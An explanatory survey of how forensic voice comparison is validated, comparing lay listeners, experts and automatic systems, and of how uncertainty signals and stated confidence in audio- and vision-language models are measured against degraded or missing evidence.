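Some courts have doubted that they need an expert or a system. In *United States v Arce-Lopez* (2013), a federal court in Puerto Rico excluded an expert because the jury was "perfectly well-equipped" to compare the voices itself. *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (Basu, Bali and colleagues, 2022) tested that assumption.

The study used 61 pairs of recordings, 31 with the same speaker and 30 with different speakers, which imitated the conditions of a real case. One recording in each pair was like a landline call with people talking in the background, and the other was like a police interview in an echoing room with a noisy ventilation system. Each recording lasted about 15 seconds. The 169 listeners, all of whom said they had a degree, heard the recordings online and could replay them as often as they liked. They then stated how many times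 more probable the voices were if they came from the same speaker than if they came from different speakers, or the reverse.

The automatic system had a Cllr of 0.42 on these pairs, and the best of the 169 listeners had 0.51. Of the listeners, 104 had a Cllr of 1 or more, so they did no better than someone who gave a likelihood ratio of 1 every time. Australians, who knew the accent in the recordings, did best as a group, followed by North Americans and then Spanish speakers. Most of the Australians overestimated how often they would be right. More than 90% of all listeners leaned more towards "different speakers" than the system did.

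Basu and colleagues then recruited 57 more North Americans, showed them the system's ratio for each pair, and explained how the system had performed in testing. These people did much better than those who had only listened, but none had a better Cllr than the system. The best participant, with a Cllr of 0.43, gave answers close to the system's throughout. Companies that promise human review of every alert should consider that a reviewer who simply replays the recording may make the result worse.

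A jury can discuss the recordings, and that seems to help. Bali, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, asked 23 groups of Australians to agree on a ratio for each of 12 pairs from the earlier study. They wanted groups of 12, like juries, but recruitment was difficult and only one group reached that size. The groups did better than individuals, and better than the average of their own members' separate answers. Still, 18 of the 23 groups had a worse Cllr than the system.

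The system's lead mostly disappeared when Bali and colleagues counted errors instead. If an answer of 1 counted as an error, 13 groups made more errors than the system, eight made the same number and two made fewer. If such answers were left out, only ten groups did worse than the system and eight did better. The groups often favored the correct conclusion, but their ratios were much closer to 1 than the system's, so even their correct answers provided only weak evidence.

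The second study also shows how misleading a small test can be. The system's Cllr was 0.60 on the 12 pairs, compared with 0.42 on the full 61. The researchers had chosen the 12 to cover the range of the system's earlier results evenly, so they included an unusually large share of pairs on which it had performed poorly. When the researchers drew 12 pairs at random many times, the most common Cllr was 0.41.

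Both studies come from a team that helped to develop the system, and one member, Morrison, directs a company that sells forensic services. More importantly, the team had calibrated the system on other recordings made under the same conditions, whereas the listeners had no training or feedback. Basu and colleagues reply that judges get no training or feedback either. That is fair for a courtroom, but the results support a system calibrated for the conditions of the case and are little evidence about software used without that calibration. Under other conditions, people have also outperformed an automatic system. Bali and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with clear sentences under two seconds long, in which the pooled and calibrated answers of lay listeners had a Cllr of 0.425, compared with 0.737 for an older automatic system.

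### Experts who give untested numbers

Many voice experts do not use an automatic system. In a 2011 survey that Morrison and Enzinger describe, 25 of 35 practitioners combined careful listening with acoustic measurements, and seven used an automatic approach. Many experts who make measurements still judge the strength of the evidence from experience. If such an expert reports a ratio of 30, the figure looks like the output of a tested system, but no test results show whether the expert's ratios are well calibrated.

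Experience may well help. Basu and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which trained practitioners equalled or beat the automatic systems of the time. But those studies measured how often the practitioners were right, and an expert can be right most of the time while giving ratios that are far too large. Other experts run a tested system and then adjust its answer by ear. The test results don't apply to the adjusted figure unless someone has tested the expert and the system together.

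Human experts can also be tested, using a procedure called blind grouping. One practitioner cuts up the case recordings and mixes them with recordings of other people, and a second sorts the pieces by speaker without knowing which is which. Mistakes on the other people's recordings show how far to trust the sorting. *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison* (2023), which is about human experts, reports that the field recognises the need to show that its methods are valid.

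Fatigue limits how many pairs of recordings a human listener can be tested on. Basu and colleagues first planned to use 122 pairs, but halved the number because pilot listeners found the test too tiring. Software can complete all 9,831 pairs in the full forensic_eval_01 test. A human expert could pass a reasonable test and still have no grounds for reporting a ratio in the thousands, because the test would contain too few pairs to support one.

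Defenders of experts' judgement reply that some cases have no matching data, for example when a caller whispers or speaks a language that few people have recorded. Under the consensus, a practitioner who cannot find or make suitable test recordings should not run the system, but the court may hear the case recording anyway. Basu and colleagues describe how this happened in *R v Flynn* (2008). Experts had said that the covert recordings were too poor to compare, yet police officers identified the voices at trial. The Court of Appeal ruled that the jury should not have heard the officers' evidence, but seemed to think that jurors could compare the voices themselves.

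If an expert says nothing, the comparison may be left to people who are worse at it. That is a good reason to let experts describe what they hear and explain why the recording cannot support a firm conclusion. It does not justify giving a number, because the number is less reliable without test data, however badly the court needs one.

### What an AI developer would have to publish

The consensus covers only evidence for court and expressly excludes investigative uses, so it does not cover prison alerts. But its reasons for testing apply to any system whose output someone will act on. To meet the same standard, a company selling voice software would have to publish test results for the version its customers use, and test again after each update. It would need to report how many people's voices the test included, who they were, which phones and noise levels it covered, how much speech each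 recording contained, and whether any of the voices had also been used in training. It would also need to give Cllr and the full range of ratios separately for each set of conditions, since an overall average could hide poor results on short, noisy calls.

Software also has an advantage over a laboratory because it can measure the noise, length of speech and compression in every new recording and compare them with the test conditions. It could then withhold a ratio when the recording falls outside those conditions or when the ratio is far beyond any in the test.

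The forensic_eval_01 recordings let developers compare systems on equal terms, and the system in the listener studies had a Cllr of 0.21 on the full-length versions. But every speaker is an Australian man, and the recording conditions come from a single case. A prison would need recordings from its own phones. Prisoners share PINs, so the prison couldn't rely on PINs to label the recordings. Some pairs labeled as the same speaker would contain two people. Someone would have to confirm each speaker's identity another way.

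A general-purpose multimodal model needs one more step, because its developers must first get a usable score out of it. They can then convert and test the score in the same way.

Software that detects synthetic speech has a harder version of the population problem. It compares the proposition that a person spoke with the proposition that a program generated the voice, so the test has to include the programs a forger might have used. Suppose that 90% of genuine recordings pass as natural, and 1% of fakes from the programs in the test do too. A pass is then 90 times as probable for a genuine recording as for one of those fakes. If 45% of the fakes from a newer program pass, the ratio for that program is only 2. The developer would therefore have to report the date of the test and the programs it included, and repeat the test as new programs appear.

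## Measuring a multimodal model's uncertainty from its outputs

Researchers estimate a multimodal model's uncertainty by looking at the probabilities it assigns to the words it writes, or by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. The resulting internal uncertainty signals are meant to show which answers are likely to be wrong.

### The main signals

In an invented example, an investigator asks an audio-language model which word a caller used on a bad line. The options are A for "stuff", B for "staff", C for "stash" and D for "stack", and the model has to begin its answer with a letter. It gives A a probability of 70%, B 20%, and C and D 5% each. The simplest signal is the top-token probability, which here is 0.70. (A token is a word or piece of a word.)

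Entropy takes the other options into account too:

entropy = −Σ p × log2(p)

In the example, the entropy is 1.26 bits. It would be 0 if the model put all its probability on one letter, and 2 bits if it gave all four letters the same probability.

For longer answers, researchers often use predictive entropy. They have the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and compute the probability of each complete answer:

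predictive entropy = average of −log p(answer)

Long answers have low probabilities because they contain more tokens, so a common variant divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. Both versions combine uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about how to word them.

Semantic entropy is designed to ignore the wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Suppose that a model answers ten times when asked what made a thud on a recording. It answers "a door slamming" five times, "someone shutting a door" twice, and "a door", "a punch" and "someone being hit" once each. Counted as strings of words, these are five different answers with an entropy of 1.96 bits. To compute semantic entropy, a second language model checks whether each answer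 implies the other, and groups those that do. That leaves eight answers about a door and two about a blow:

semantic entropy = −(0.8 × log2 0.8 + 0.2 × log2 0.2) = 0.72 bits

In a multiple-choice test, researchers don't need to group answers by meaning, because they can count how often the model picks each letter. They call this version discrete semantic entropy.

The last signal is a self-check. The developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether the recording supports it, and allows only "true" or "false" as a reply. If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.2, the signal is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. This figure comes from token probabilities, so it can differ from the confidence the model states when asked.

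### Scoring a signal with AUROC

Researchers usually compare signals by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right answer, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5.

Suppose a model gets two answers wrong, with uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right, with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in five of them, so AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Dividing every uncertainty by ten would not change the AUROC, because only the order matters. AUROC therefore measures discrimination but not calibration.

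### Which signal works best on audio

*Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, April 2026) was the first systematic comparison for audio-language models. The researchers tested Audio Flamingo 3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni. Each model answered every question once with very little randomness, and the researchers marked that answer right or wrong. They then drew ten more answers with greater randomness to compute the entropies.

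On four benchmarks of general listening and reasoning, semantic entropy, its discrete version and the self-check usually beat predictive entropy. For the larger Qwen model on MMAU, a test covering speech, music and everyday sounds, the AUROC was 0.85 for discrete semantic entropy, 0.82 for the self-check and 0.64 for predictive entropy. The better measures can be useful for deciding which answers to withhold. The model got 71% of the questions right, but when Kuan and colleagues discarded its answers step by step, starting with the most uncertain, the accuracy of the remaining answers averaged 90% across the steps.

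The ranking became unreliable on two benchmarks that test whether a model invents things. AQUA-Bench includes questions that the recording cannot answer or that have no correct option. On these questions and the rest of AQUA-Bench, the self-check had an AUROC of 0.79 for the larger Qwen model but 0.52, barely better than chance, for the smaller one. On the other benchmark, which tests whether models report sounds that are not there, its AUROC was 0.44 for Audio Flamingo 3, so it tended to rate wrong answers as slightly safer than right ones. A developer could not have predicted these failures from the general benchmarks.

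*Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (Grace and Wang, September 2026) reached a different conclusion after testing four models on five benchmarks. The models were told to give the letter of their answer first. Top-token probability, read from that first token, had the best average AUROC, at .740. Discrete semantic entropy averaged .708, although it required ten extra answers to every question. The self-checks were weak. One, in which the model judged whether the audio supported its answer, averaged .596, and on AQUA-Bench it ranged from .270 for one model to .910 for another.

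Both studies report results for the larger Qwen2.5-Omni and for Audio Flamingo 3 on the same five benchmarks. Setting the AUROCs for the Qwen model side by side shows where the studies disagree:

| Benchmark | Discrete semantic entropy, Kuan and colleagues | Discrete semantic entropy, Grace and Wang | Top-token probability, Grace and Wang | Self-check, Kuan and colleagues | Self-check modelled on theirs, Grace and Wang |
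|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| MMAR | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| MMSU | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| SAKURA | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| AQUA-Bench | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.46 |

For this model, the two studies agree closely on discrete semantic entropy. Much of their apparent conflict over token probabilities arises because they measured different things. Kuan and colleagues computed entropy over whole answers, where variation in wording can hide uncertainty about which option is right. They did not test the first token alone. When the first token is the option letter, its probability directly measures that uncertainty, while counting letters in ten repeated answers only estimates it roughly. A model that gives A a probability of 97% will answer A all ten times in about 74% of cases, so it will often look as certain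 as a model that gives A 99.9%.

The gap between the self-checks is harder to explain, because Grace and Wang modelled one of theirs on the earlier study and still got far lower figures. Small differences in the prompts or test procedure may be responsible, but neither paper establishes the cause. A signal that depends so much on its setup is a poor choice for a product unless the developer tests the exact version that customers will use.

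The order of the options also affects a model's accuracy. Audio Flamingo 3 scored only 18% on AQUA-Bench in the April study. Grace and Wang moved the correct answer through every position and found that the model got 19.7% right when the answer was option E, where the benchmark places the choice to abstain, compared with 54.5% in the other positions. The low score may largely reflect a bias against option E rather than an inability to recognise unanswerable questions.

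Investigators rarely give a model a list of options, so the results for free-form answers are more relevant to them. Grace and Wang removed the options from four of the benchmarks and had another language model grade the answers. Average accuracy fell from 57.6% to 36.6%. The best signals were semantic entropy, with an average AUROC of .697, and the entropy of the most uncertain token anywhere in the answer, with .694. The first token was less useful because an opening such as "The man says" doesn't yet show what the answer will be. An AUROC of about .70 means that if we pair a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer looks more uncertain in roughly three out of ten pairs.

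These models are all fairly small, and their developers publish their inner workings. Stronger models may give better signals, but outsiders often cannot compute all of those signals because some commercial services do not reveal full token probabilities. Customers of these services can still ask the same question ten times and compare the answers.

### How much of the confidence comes from the recording

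Grace and Wang also removed parts of the input but kept the answer options. Removing the question reduced AUROC by .010 on average, and removing the audio reduced it by .101. The question mattered little partly because a model can infer it from the options. For example, a model offered "a dog barking" and "a car horn" can guess that it should name the sound.

Grace and Wang conclude that uncertainty depends much more on the audio than on the question, but the signals still worked to some extent without any audio. On MMAU, the AUROC of first-token entropy fell only from .821 to .728. Some of a signal's apparent performance therefore comes from separating questions that are easy to guess from those that are hard to guess. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* found that models keep 60–72% of their accuracy without audio. It cites an MMAU question about the source of a "moo" sound. A model can correctly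 answer "cow" with high confidence without processing the recording.

To find out how much the audio contributes to a particular answer, Grace and Wang run the model a second time with silence in place of the recording. They compare the results in several ways. One, which they call weighted support, uses the probability of the chosen answer with the audio and with silence:

weighted support = p(audio) × (p(audio) − p(silence))

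Another, unexplained entropy, starts with the entropy of the answer and subtracts half of the reduction that the audio brought about:

unexplained entropy = H(audio) − ½ × (H(silence) − H(audio))

Unexplained entropy detected errors about as well as top-token probability did, with an average AUROC of roughly .73 across the study. But it can misrepresent the strength of the evidence. If the probability of "yes" on a yes-or-no question is 60% with silence and 90% with audio, unexplained entropy is 0.22 bits. If the audio raises "yes" from 10% to 90%, a much bigger change, unexplained entropy is 0.47 bits, which makes the evidence look weaker. This happens because entropy is the same at 10% and 90%, so the formula treats the audio as having explained nothing. Weighted support ranks the two cases correctly, at 0.27 and 0.72, but its scale doesn't allow a decision maker to combine it with other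 evidence.

Odds provide such a scale. The following calculation is an illustration that does not come from Grace and Wang. Bayes' rule multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio to get posterior odds, so dividing the odds with audio by the odds with silence should recover the ratio:

| Probability of "yes" with silence | Probability of "yes" with audio | Odds with audio ÷ odds with silence |
|---|---|---|
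| 90% | 90% | 9 ÷ 9 = 1 |
| 60% | 90% | 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6 |
| 10% | 90% | 9 ÷ 0.111 = 81 |

The user sees "90%" in every case, whether the recording added nothing or overturned a strong expectation.

The last column is a likelihood ratio only if both percentages are calibrated, because an error in either one changes the result. For example, if a well-calibrated model would have given 30% with silence instead of 10%, the correct ratio is 21, not 81.

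Silence must also be a fair stand-in for having no evidence. One reason to doubt this is that models react to silence. Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, gave models written questions that needed no audio, with five seconds of silence attached. On a set of arithmetic problems, about 10% of the answers from a small Qwen2.5-Omni model changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, though its overall accuracy stayed the same. Noise had a similar effect, and longer silences had a larger one.

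The other reason is that silence can be evidence. If the question is whether anyone shouted during a call, a silent recording shows that nobody did. A probability of 10% with silence might then reflect the silent recording rather than the model's probability before processing any audio, which would make the ratio of 81 far too high. Leaving out the audio avoids this, but some models may behave oddly without it. A developer could try silence, noise and no audio, and report how much the ratio changes, much as Lund and Iyer want forensic experts to report how much their results depend on their assumptions. Better still, the developer could treat the ratio as a raw score and calibrate it on recordings with known answers.

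Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy (2025), in *FESTA*, check a model's use of the recording in another way. They were concerned about models that give the same wrong answer whatever the input, which repeated sampling cannot detect because the answers all agree. Their method makes some changes that should not affect the answer, such as adding noise or rephrasing the question, and others that should reverse it, such as asking which sound came first instead of which came last. Uncertainty is high if the answer changes when it should not or stays the same when it should change:

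uncertainty = −ln(share of harmless changes that leave the answer alone) − ln(share of reversing changes that alter it)

Suppose a model keeps its answer after 95% of the harmless changes but alters it after only 10% of the reversing ones. Its uncertainty is 0.05 + 2.30 = 2.35, nearly all of it because the model failed to respond to changes that mattered. On 100 sound-counting questions, Qwen2-Audio's AUROC rose from 0.49 with ordinary entropy to 0.83 with this measure. The method requires about 20 extra runs per question, and somebody has to work out which changes should reverse the answer, which is easy for questions about the order of two sounds but much harder for "who is speaking?"

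### What happens with images

*VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four of the usual signals find errors when an image conflicts with what a model would expect. It used pairs of pictures with the same question, one picture fitting common knowledge and the other contradicting it. All four signals did much worse on the contradictory pictures, and entropy lost 40.9% of its performance. This is a serious problem for investigators, because the most important recordings are often those that contradict what everyone expected. The paper's own method, which inspired Grace and Wang's unexplained entropy, hides the parts of the image that the model relied on most and measures how much the model's uncertainty grows. With one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, this method reached an AUROC of 77.0% on the same dataset, while semantic entropy reached 63.7%.

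In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models and eight uncertainty measures on 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images, such as X-rays and tissue samples. They then replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct", which became the right answer. Accuracy fell by between 12 and 33 percentage points, depending on the model. Average uncertainty rarely rose to match, and it fell with some combinations of model and measure. A clinician relying on these measures would have had little warning that the answers had become much less reliable.

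The same thing could happen in a voice case. If an investigator asks whether prisoner A or prisoner B is speaking, when it could also be prisoner C, the model may still divide nearly all its probability between A and B. Its confidence in A would then show only that A fits better than B. Forensic experts face the same difficulty when they choose the alternative speaker for a comparison, but they are supposed to state their choice in the report.

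Fazla and colleagues also found that the uncertainty measures tended to work poorly on the kinds of questions the models often got wrong. The most accurate model got 69.3% of questions about MRI scans right, and its uncertainty measures worked best on those questions. It got 32.3% right on tissue samples, where no measure had an AUROC above about 0.60. Not every model showed this pattern, but it undermines the idea of using uncertainty to catch errors on unfamiliar or difficult material.

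The measures did have some value in identifying fragile answers. With the same model, the probability of the chosen letter on the original question helped predict which correct answers would become wrong when the researchers added a "none" option, with an AUROC of 0.80. The AUROC was 0.65 when "none" replaced the correct option.

Even a signal that detects doubt correctly may not help a user decide what to do about it. The user should retake a blurred image but rephrase a vague question. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around this distinction. Its core is 600 examples from a collection of photographs and questions submitted by blind people. A quarter are clear, and the rest are uncertain because of the image, the question, or a mismatch between the two, such as a question about "the bottle" when the picture contains several.

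Wang and colleagues tested how well nine measures separated each uncertain group from the clear examples. Results depended heavily on the model. With Qwen-VL, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.85 for image problems, 0.89 for question problems and 0.81 for mismatches. With LLaVA, the figures were 0.63, 0.73 and 0.62. Even a measure that rises for all three kinds of problem does not show which one is present, so a user who sees a high number still does not know whether to retake the picture or rewrite the question.

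The researchers also deliberately damaged clear images and questions to see whether uncertainty rose when a model began to make mistakes. Blurring the image changed Qwen-VL's answers from right to wrong on 64.7% of questions about objects' attributes. In a similar test on whether objects were present, the rise in uncertainty after blurring was only weakly related to which answers went wrong. The uncertainty measures responded better to typing errors in the question, which did less harm. A bad line is the nearest equivalent of blur in a phone call, so a developer should test whether uncertainty rises as the line gets worse.

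### Why a good ranking is not yet a probability

Even if a signal ranks a model's answers well, giving the user the number itself would mislead them, as results on both audio and images show.

Olvera, Stamatiadis and Richard (2026), in *Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning*, had four audio-language models answer each of 1,000 questions 16 times, and took the most common answer. When at least 75% of the answers agreed, the most common answer was right about 67% of the time. When between 50% and 75% agreed, it was right about 43% of the time, and with less agreement, 32%. Accuracy rose with agreement, but a reader who treated the level of agreement as a probability would be overconfident. The repeated answers are not independent, because they all come from one model processing one recording. If the model mistakes a car door for a gunshot, it may do so all 16 times.

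In the clinical study, the probability a model assigned to its chosen letter was among the best signals for ranking answers on 11 of the 12 models, but on several of them it was among the worst calibrated. With the medical model MedGemma-4B, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 56 percentage points. Fazla and colleagues therefore recommend using a signal that ranks answers well to decide when to withhold an answer, and a well-calibrated signal to show to a clinician.

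Developers who want confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones and also match actual accuracy have to measure both properties. *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) reports AUROC for the first and expected calibration error for the second. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into bands by confidence. The paper also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It estimates the margin of error by resampling whole videos instead of single questions. One benchmark had only 34 videos in the test, so even thousands of questions about them would be a small sample.

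Developers usually correct the signal by relabeling it using questions with known answers. On Olvera and colleagues' questions, a developer could replace "at least 75% agreement" with "67%". The number would then match the measured accuracy, but it would not be very informative. The three groups would get 67%, 43% and 32%, so the model could never report being 90% sure. Finer bands might help a little. The labels would also apply only to similar questions and recordings. On noisier calls, 75% agreement might mean 50% accuracy, and the clinical results show that the signal may not reflect the change.

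Another approach is to train the model to produce probabilities. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference*, trained a small model to judge how likely a statement is, given a video, a sound recording or a text. The model spreads its answer over 100 levels of confidence, and the average becomes the reported probability. On claims about videos with sound, its mean squared difference from people's probability judgments was 0.079, compared with 0.152 for a larger model without this training. But 0.079 still corresponds to a typical gap of about 28 percentage points. The test covered ten topics and used four annotators. It measured agreement with people's opinions about the evidence, whereas a court or an investigator needs probabilities that match how often the statements are true.

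Developers cannot rely on a model to make good use of its own raw uncertainty scores. Grace and Wang showed models their scores, sometimes with a calibrated summary or worked examples, and asked them to revise their answers. Numerical feedback reduced accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points, and asking the models to reason before revising increased the losses to as much as 23.6 points.

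## Checking whether a model's stated confidence follows the evidence

Many users see only what the model writes, such as "The caller said 'site' (95% sure)", and not its token probabilities or repeated answers. The model generates the "95%" as text, so it may not match any internal uncertainty signal. The simplest check is to make the evidence worse and see whether the stated confidence falls.

### The degradation test

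Testers start with recordings or images for which they know the right answers. They damage each one in steps, for example by adding more and more noise. At every step they ask the same question and request an answer with a confidence between 0% and 100%. They then compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right. These invented figures show three possible results for questions with four options:

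| Damage | Right answers | Confidence of a good witness | Confidence of a bad witness | Confidence of an uninformative witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 94% | 95% | 64% |
| Mild | 80% | 81% | 94% | 64% |
| Moderate | 55% | 57% | 92% | 64% |
| Severe | 25% | 28% | 90% | 64% |

The bad witness is perfectly calibrated on undamaged recordings, so a test that used only those would miss the fault. The uninformative witness always reports 64%, its accuracy over the whole test, so it has no overall calibration error. The same is true of System A, which answered 50% for every pair of recordings. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this holds for any constant answer equal to overall accuracy. Testers therefore need to look at each step separately.

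A model's stated confidence should fall only as far as its accuracy does. If mild noise causes no extra mistakes, the model's confidence can stay at 95%. A model may also reasonably decline to answer when the evidence is severely damaged, so testers should report how often it does.

### Results on damaged images

*Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested this on GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers applied noise, blur and JPEG compression to images, each at five levels, and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand. On 36 fairly easy questions, accuracy fell as the damage increased, while average confidence stayed roughly level. On 29 questions chosen to be very hard, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew more clearly, for all three models and all three kinds of damage.

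In one case, GPT-4V was asked what was on a sheep and correctly answered, with 95% confidence, that the sheep had a tag on its ear. With some noise added to the photo, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence. Claude did somewhat better on a photo of a bridge in Kyoto. As the blur increased, its answers drifted from Kyoto to Lake Como in Italy and its confidence fell, but never below 60%.

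The models declined to answer some questions about badly damaged images. Borszukovszki and colleagues counted these responses as neither right nor wrong, so their results cover only the questions the models attempted. The three models are also several generations old. Wang and Nalisnick (2025) found in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* that newer and larger models handled uncertain images better than earlier ones.

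Averages at each step cannot show whether a model states lower confidence in the answers it gets wrong. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, tested this on 100 food photos with six kinds of damage, including glare and low light, at three levels. For the larger of two Qwen2-VL models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.69. In low light the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.56, little better than chance. The average token probability of the same answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. The model made only six or seven errors on a typical set of 100 photos, so the AUROC for any one kind of damage is a rough estimate.

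When the smaller model ran at full numerical precision, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by only about one percentage point on average. But its confidence was only slightly better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. A developer who published only the calibration error would have made nearly useless confidence scores look excellent.

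### Differences between models

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of stated confidence in vision-language models, varied how the evidence reached the model but did not damage the images. It gave main results for ten models on questions about images, videos, facts and mathematics, and most were badly overconfident. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, GPT-4.1 got 43% right and had an expected calibration error of 53.5 percentage points. If it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence averaged about 96%.

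OpenAI's o3, which can work with the image while it reasons, did much better, getting 56% of the same problems right with a calibration error of 11 points. Xuan and colleagues conclude that reasoning with images improves calibration. But the only other model of this type they tested, o4-mini, had an error of 33 points on MathVision, and o3 had an error of 24 points on another mathematics test. OpenAI has not published enough about either model for outsiders to find out why o3 did so well.

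The same study also presented identical problems as images and as text, for instance as a graph of a function and as its equation. The larger Qwen2.5-VL model had a calibration error of 43 points with images and 20 points with text. For GPT-4.1, the errors were 22 and 13 points. A developer therefore cannot assume that results from testing a model's stated confidence on written questions also hold for images or sound.

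*Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities for seven models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about images. Token probabilities usually separated right answers from wrong ones better. On the general test MMBench, GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.91 with token probabilities and 0.70 with stated confidence. On ConBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an AUROC of 0.86 with token probabilities and 0.36 with stated confidence, so its wrong answers tended to have higher stated confidence than its right ones.

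The scoring may explain part of that last result. Dang and colleagues recorded confidence as 50% when a response left it out or did not follow the requested format, so a right answer without a figure would rank below a wrong answer stated at 90%. Token probabilities were also not always better. On the difficult test MMMU-Pro, a small InternVL model had an AUROC of 0.32 with token probabilities and 0.78 with stated confidence.

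### When the evidence is missing

The most severe form of damage removes the evidence altogether, and then the right response is to decline to answer. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, tested this with 1,404 pairs of simulated videos of moving objects. One video in each pair shows enough to answer the question. In the other, a wall hides the outcome or the video stops before the outcome is clear. Further versions keep the full video but ask something unanswerable, such as a question about a ball that does not exist. The score rewards models that can tell the two situations apart:

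score = accuracy on answerable questions × (share of unanswerable questions declined − share of answerable questions declined)

The score counts as zero if the bracket is negative, so a model that always answers gets 0, and so does one that always declines. Without any mention of declining in the prompt, the best of 16 models scored 0.29. The researchers then told the models to answer "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, which made a large difference:

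| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, ordinary prompt | Unanswerable questions declined, with the instruction | Answerable questions declined, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 64% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 4.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 25.6% |

The instruction had little downside for the first three models, but Gemma also declined a quarter of the questions it could have answered. Giving models a way to decline does not always work. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), most models rarely chose an explicit "unknown" option, even when the image was extremely degraded or absent.

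Models were also much worse at responding to missing visual evidence than to a flawed question. GPT-5 Pro declined to answer 0.4% of the time when a video stopped too early, compared with 24% when the video was complete but the question contained a false premise. An investigator's bad recording resembles the first case, since the question is sensible and only the evidence is lacking.

Pramono and colleagues then looked for signs of the missing evidence inside three models whose workings are public. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to tell answerable videos from unanswerable ones, and tested it on a different set of questions. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROC reached 0.91 but was as low as 0.57 for one combination of training and test questions. The classifier worked about as well on videos for which the model had made up an answer.

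This signal can affect what the model writes. When the prompt included the instruction about "I don't know", artificially strengthening the signal in Qwen raised the share of answerable questions that the model declined from 11% to 54%. Under the ordinary prompt, the share rose only from 0% to 1%. So the model's internal activity contained usable information about the missing evidence, but the ordinary prompt kept that information from affecting the answer. The other two models did not depend as strongly on the prompt.

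### The gap in testing on sound

No published study seems to have run the full degradation test on sound, with an answer and a stated percentage at every level of damage. *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (Javadi, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The study mixed speech with noise at signal-to-noise ratios from 20 decibels (speech at ten times the amplitude of the noise) down to −20 decibels (noise at ten times the amplitude of the speech). Qwen2-Audio transcribed each recording and was asked separately whether its transcript would be free of errors. It usually answered yes, even for recordings where it got many words wrong. Showing it one reliable and one unreliable example first helped only modestly.

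A yes-or-no question cannot show whether confidence declines gradually. The standard was also strict, because a single wrong word made "yes" incorrect. But other results suggest that the problem is real. According to *HalluAudio* (2026), many audio-language models write fluent, specific transcripts of clips with no intelligible speech. Grace and Wang found that even an internal signal, average entropy, rose by only .016 when they removed the audio.

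Tests of speech-recognition software suggest that a model's confidence may stop following the evidence only when the evidence is very poor. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested Whisper, using its token probabilities as the measure of confidence. Its errors rose quickly once the noise was stronger than the speech, but its calibration held up until the noise was 5 to 10 decibels stronger. Beyond that, between 10% and 20% of all the tokens it wrote were wrong despite a confidence above 70%, which a test limited to moderate noise would have missed.

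A developer of software for prison calls could run the missing test fairly cheaply by playing known sentences through the prison's own phones, mixing them with increasing noise, and asking the software about one word in each sentence. The developer should measure accuracy at each step rather than infer it from the noise level, because Javadi and colleagues found that the amount of noise needed to spoil a transcript varied widely between recordings.

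### Stated confidence as testimony

All these tests judge stated confidence by how often the answers are right. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* (ICML 2026) argues that this is a category error, because calibration suits measurements such as token probabilities, whereas "I'm 95% sure" is testimony. People judge witnesses by whether they have good reasons and whether they back down when they should. A model's testimony about an image is also perceptual, so the trust it deserves depends on what the model took in from the image.

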